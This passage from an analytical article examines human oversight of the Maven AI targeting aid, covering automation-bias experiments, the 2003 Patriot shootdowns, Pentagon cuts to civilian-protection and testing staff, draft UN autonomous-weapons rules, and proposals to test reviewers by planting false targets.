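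To prove that a failure to take precautions was a war crime, a prosecutor would also have to show that someone meant to attack civilians or consciously accepted the risk. Bo argues that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of this. Software complicates such a case because investigators may be unable to reconstruct what an officer saw. Bo suggests that logs of each decision would help.

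### Would the new UN rules apply?

Governments meeting in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to begin drafting international rules on autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to produce a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The rules probably wouldn't apply to Maven as officials describe its use.

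The talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, so they do not cover a program that ranks targets for an officer to approve. They could still affect decision aids if the drafters defined real human control. For example, if the definition required a person to have enough time and information to refuse a strike, an arrangement where officers approved everything within seconds might count as autonomous. There is no text yet, so this is speculation.

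### What experiments show about automation bias

None of these rules covers how a reviewer can avoid automation bias. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports the largest experiment on this bias in a military setting, in which 9,000 adults in nine countries did the same aircraft-identification task that the West Point cadets did later.

People who knew the least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. People with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty also mattered, as did whether the researchers had described the adviser as highly competent.

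This pattern is worrying for a force that is quickly giving AI tools to many people, because many of Maven's users probably have a little knowledge of AI. But the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the result may not apply to trained analysts.

Training seems to help, since the cadets followed wrong algorithmic advice about 8% of the time, compared with 18% for civilians. Reviewers in the illustration above would let through about 2 of the 20 wrong recommendations at the cadets' rate and about 4 at the civilians' rate, instead of 10.

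Both figures are probably too optimistic for a targeting cell. Everyone in these experiments had to make a judgement before seeing the advice, so they had an opinion to compare it with. An analyst using Maven sees the yellow box and its label together with the image. The experiments were also too short to show what happens to someone's attention after 200 correct recommendations.

The order of the steps would be easy to change. Software could show an analyst the image first and reveal its own label only after the analyst has recorded what is in it. This would take longer, so a force might do it only for a sample of detections or only for buildings. No public account describes US forces doing this with Maven.

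It makes sense for the cadets to put more trust in an adviser with a record of extensive testing if the testing took place and covered the conditions they faced. If a model reaches users within 30 days of release, approval for use may give them the same confidence after much less testing.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Automation bias in targeting is older than machine learning. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Patriot used rules written by engineers to classify incoming objects by features such as speed and flight path.

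British investigators found that the software had classified the Tornado as a radar-homing missile. The aircraft had not answered the battery's electronic request to identify itself as friendly. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and fired.

According to Kane and Chaudhry, the batteries ran largely automatically, and their crews learned from this to trust the output unconditionally. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that operators had no way to question the sensor data once the system's assumptions no longer held.

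The assumptions failed partly because real missiles were so rare. The task force counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of ballistic missiles. If the software had mistaken only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. A crew that had heard the system was extremely accurate would have been right about almost every aircraft, but would have badly underestimated the chance, nearly one in three, that a missile alarm was false.

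A person was present at each Patriot battery, so the shootdowns are good evidence that presence alone is not a safeguard. They are less useful for judging Maven, because Patriot crews feared that a missile would hit them or the troops they were protecting within a minute, while an officer considering a strike on a building can usually wait. The two cases are more alike when the officer has only the software's label to rely on.

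### Fewer people to do the checking

The Pentagon has cut the staff who work on preventing and investigating civilian harm. Its main office for this work, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which opened in 2023, went from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, according to an unreleased official report described in The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). At Central Command, which ran the war with Iran, a team of ten shrank to one person, according to the command's chief, Admiral Brad Cooper.

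These teams train commands, study how civilians live in an area and help to assess reports of deaths, but they do not approve strikes. The cuts are therefore likely to do the most damage to estimates of civilian harm before a strike and investigations after it. The Pentagon also stopped building a database for tracking civilian harm. In May 2026 its inspector general described the protection work as largely "inactive". That month, Cooper said he knew of one active civilian casualty investigation from the use of 13,629 munitions.

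Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents of civilian harm in Iran since the war began, so the one investigation may not cover every error. Inquiries are also the only way to learn how often the earlier checks fail. If the military investigates almost nothing, it cannot know whether its reviewers catch half of the errors or nearly all of them.

The Pentagon has given little explanation for ending the database. The unreleased report cites a "realignment of priorities and resources", and Hegseth's office did not answer some of The Intercept's questions. Hegseth's public statements suggest a broader reason. Shortly after the war began, he criticised "stupid rules of engagement" and said they interfere with winning (Michigan Public, 2026). More than a dozen current and former national security staff, nearly all unnamed, told ProPublica that the administration had also lowered the level of authority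 needed to use lethal force and widened the categories of targets.

The loss of the staff may matter less than one would expect from the numbers. One defence official told The Intercept that Hegseth's subordinates would have sidelined even a full team. Wes Bryant, who led civilian harm assessment at the centre until he lost his job, said the centre now has little or no influence on operations. Bryant has an obvious grievance, but a serving official agreed with him.

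Software is taking over some of the work. The centre built an AI assistant that helps staff analyse where civilians are, and in an Army exercise it cut the time to produce an assessment by 97%. This could help, particularly in units that would otherwise produce no assessment. A current official said that a related tool built with Maven gave civilians a "better layer of protection". The Intercept gives no figures for how accurate the faster assessments were, and there are now fewer specialists to catch errors in them.

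There are also fewer people to test the tools. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's independent office for testing weapons, by about half. He gave the office seven days to make the cut, and it has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list, according to Kane and Chaudhry. In his order, Hegseth described the lost functions as redundant and not required by law. The department's Responsible AI Office, which had begun to write clearer testing procedures, lost staff through buyouts and an order to return to in-person work.

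The wider argument for such changes is that the military buys new weapons too slowly. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) quotes Hegseth calling the pace "unacceptably slow", and Palantir's chief technology officer blames regulation and bureaucracy for weakening the West against China. Slow purchasing can lead to deaths if troops go without something they need. But Toh and Ayoub point out that many of the companies' systems are proprietary, so the Pentagon may lack the data to check them itself, and with fewer testers it depends more on what the vendors say.

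### Does approval become a formality?

Hudson, a critic of these systems, writes that people are not exercising independent judgement when they see only the final recommendation, cannot inspect the data behind it and have seconds to decide. Toh and Ayoub similarly warn that operators may become too willing to defer to an algorithm. The software's supporters reply that it takes over the dull work of gathering data and leaves people more time to think.

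That reply can be tested against supporters' own figures. Drew Cukor said analysts used to spend only 3% of their time on analysis. If so, software that did all of the gathering would let them handle about 33 times as many targets and still give each one as much thought as before. In the Scarlet Dragon exercises, however, a cell using Maven matched an older cell that had 100 times as many people. If the work per target fell by the same factor, each target received 1% of the earlier time, so analysts spent at most a third as long thinking about it as they used to.

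This calculation is rough, because Cukor was giving an impression and the two cells differed in many ways. But it shows that both sides can be right, depending on the pace. Software that makes a team ten times faster can leave time for more careful checks than before. On these numbers, any gain beyond about thirtyfold has to come from spending less time on judgement. An unnamed official claimed a fiftyfold gain in targeting, which would be past that point.

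The critics also put too much emphasis on the shortage of time. Staff reviewed the building at Minab several times over the years, when they were not in a hurry, and still left it on the list. Another hour may add nothing if reviewers look at the same record again, whereas a recent photograph could be enough to reveal the error in five minutes. The time the system saves protects civilians only if the force uses it to examine evidence that did not come from that system.

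Rejection rates would provide some evidence of whether officers catch errors. If officers approve 99.9% of recommendations while 2% are wrong, they are missing nearly all of the errors. The Pentagon has not published a rejection rate for Maven. Even a high rate would not prove that officers catch errors, because they might reject targets for lack of ammunition without questioning whether the targets were real.

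A better test would be to plant errors. Airport security services add images of fake weapons to X-ray screens and count how many the staff notice. In a military exercise, organisers could put 100 wrong targets, such as schools with outdated military labels, among several thousand correct ones and have reviewers work at wartime speed. If the reviewers caught 50, their true detection rate for that kind of error would probably be between 40% and 60%. Repeating the exercise once with more time and once with compulsory vetting would show which change helps reviewers catch more errors.
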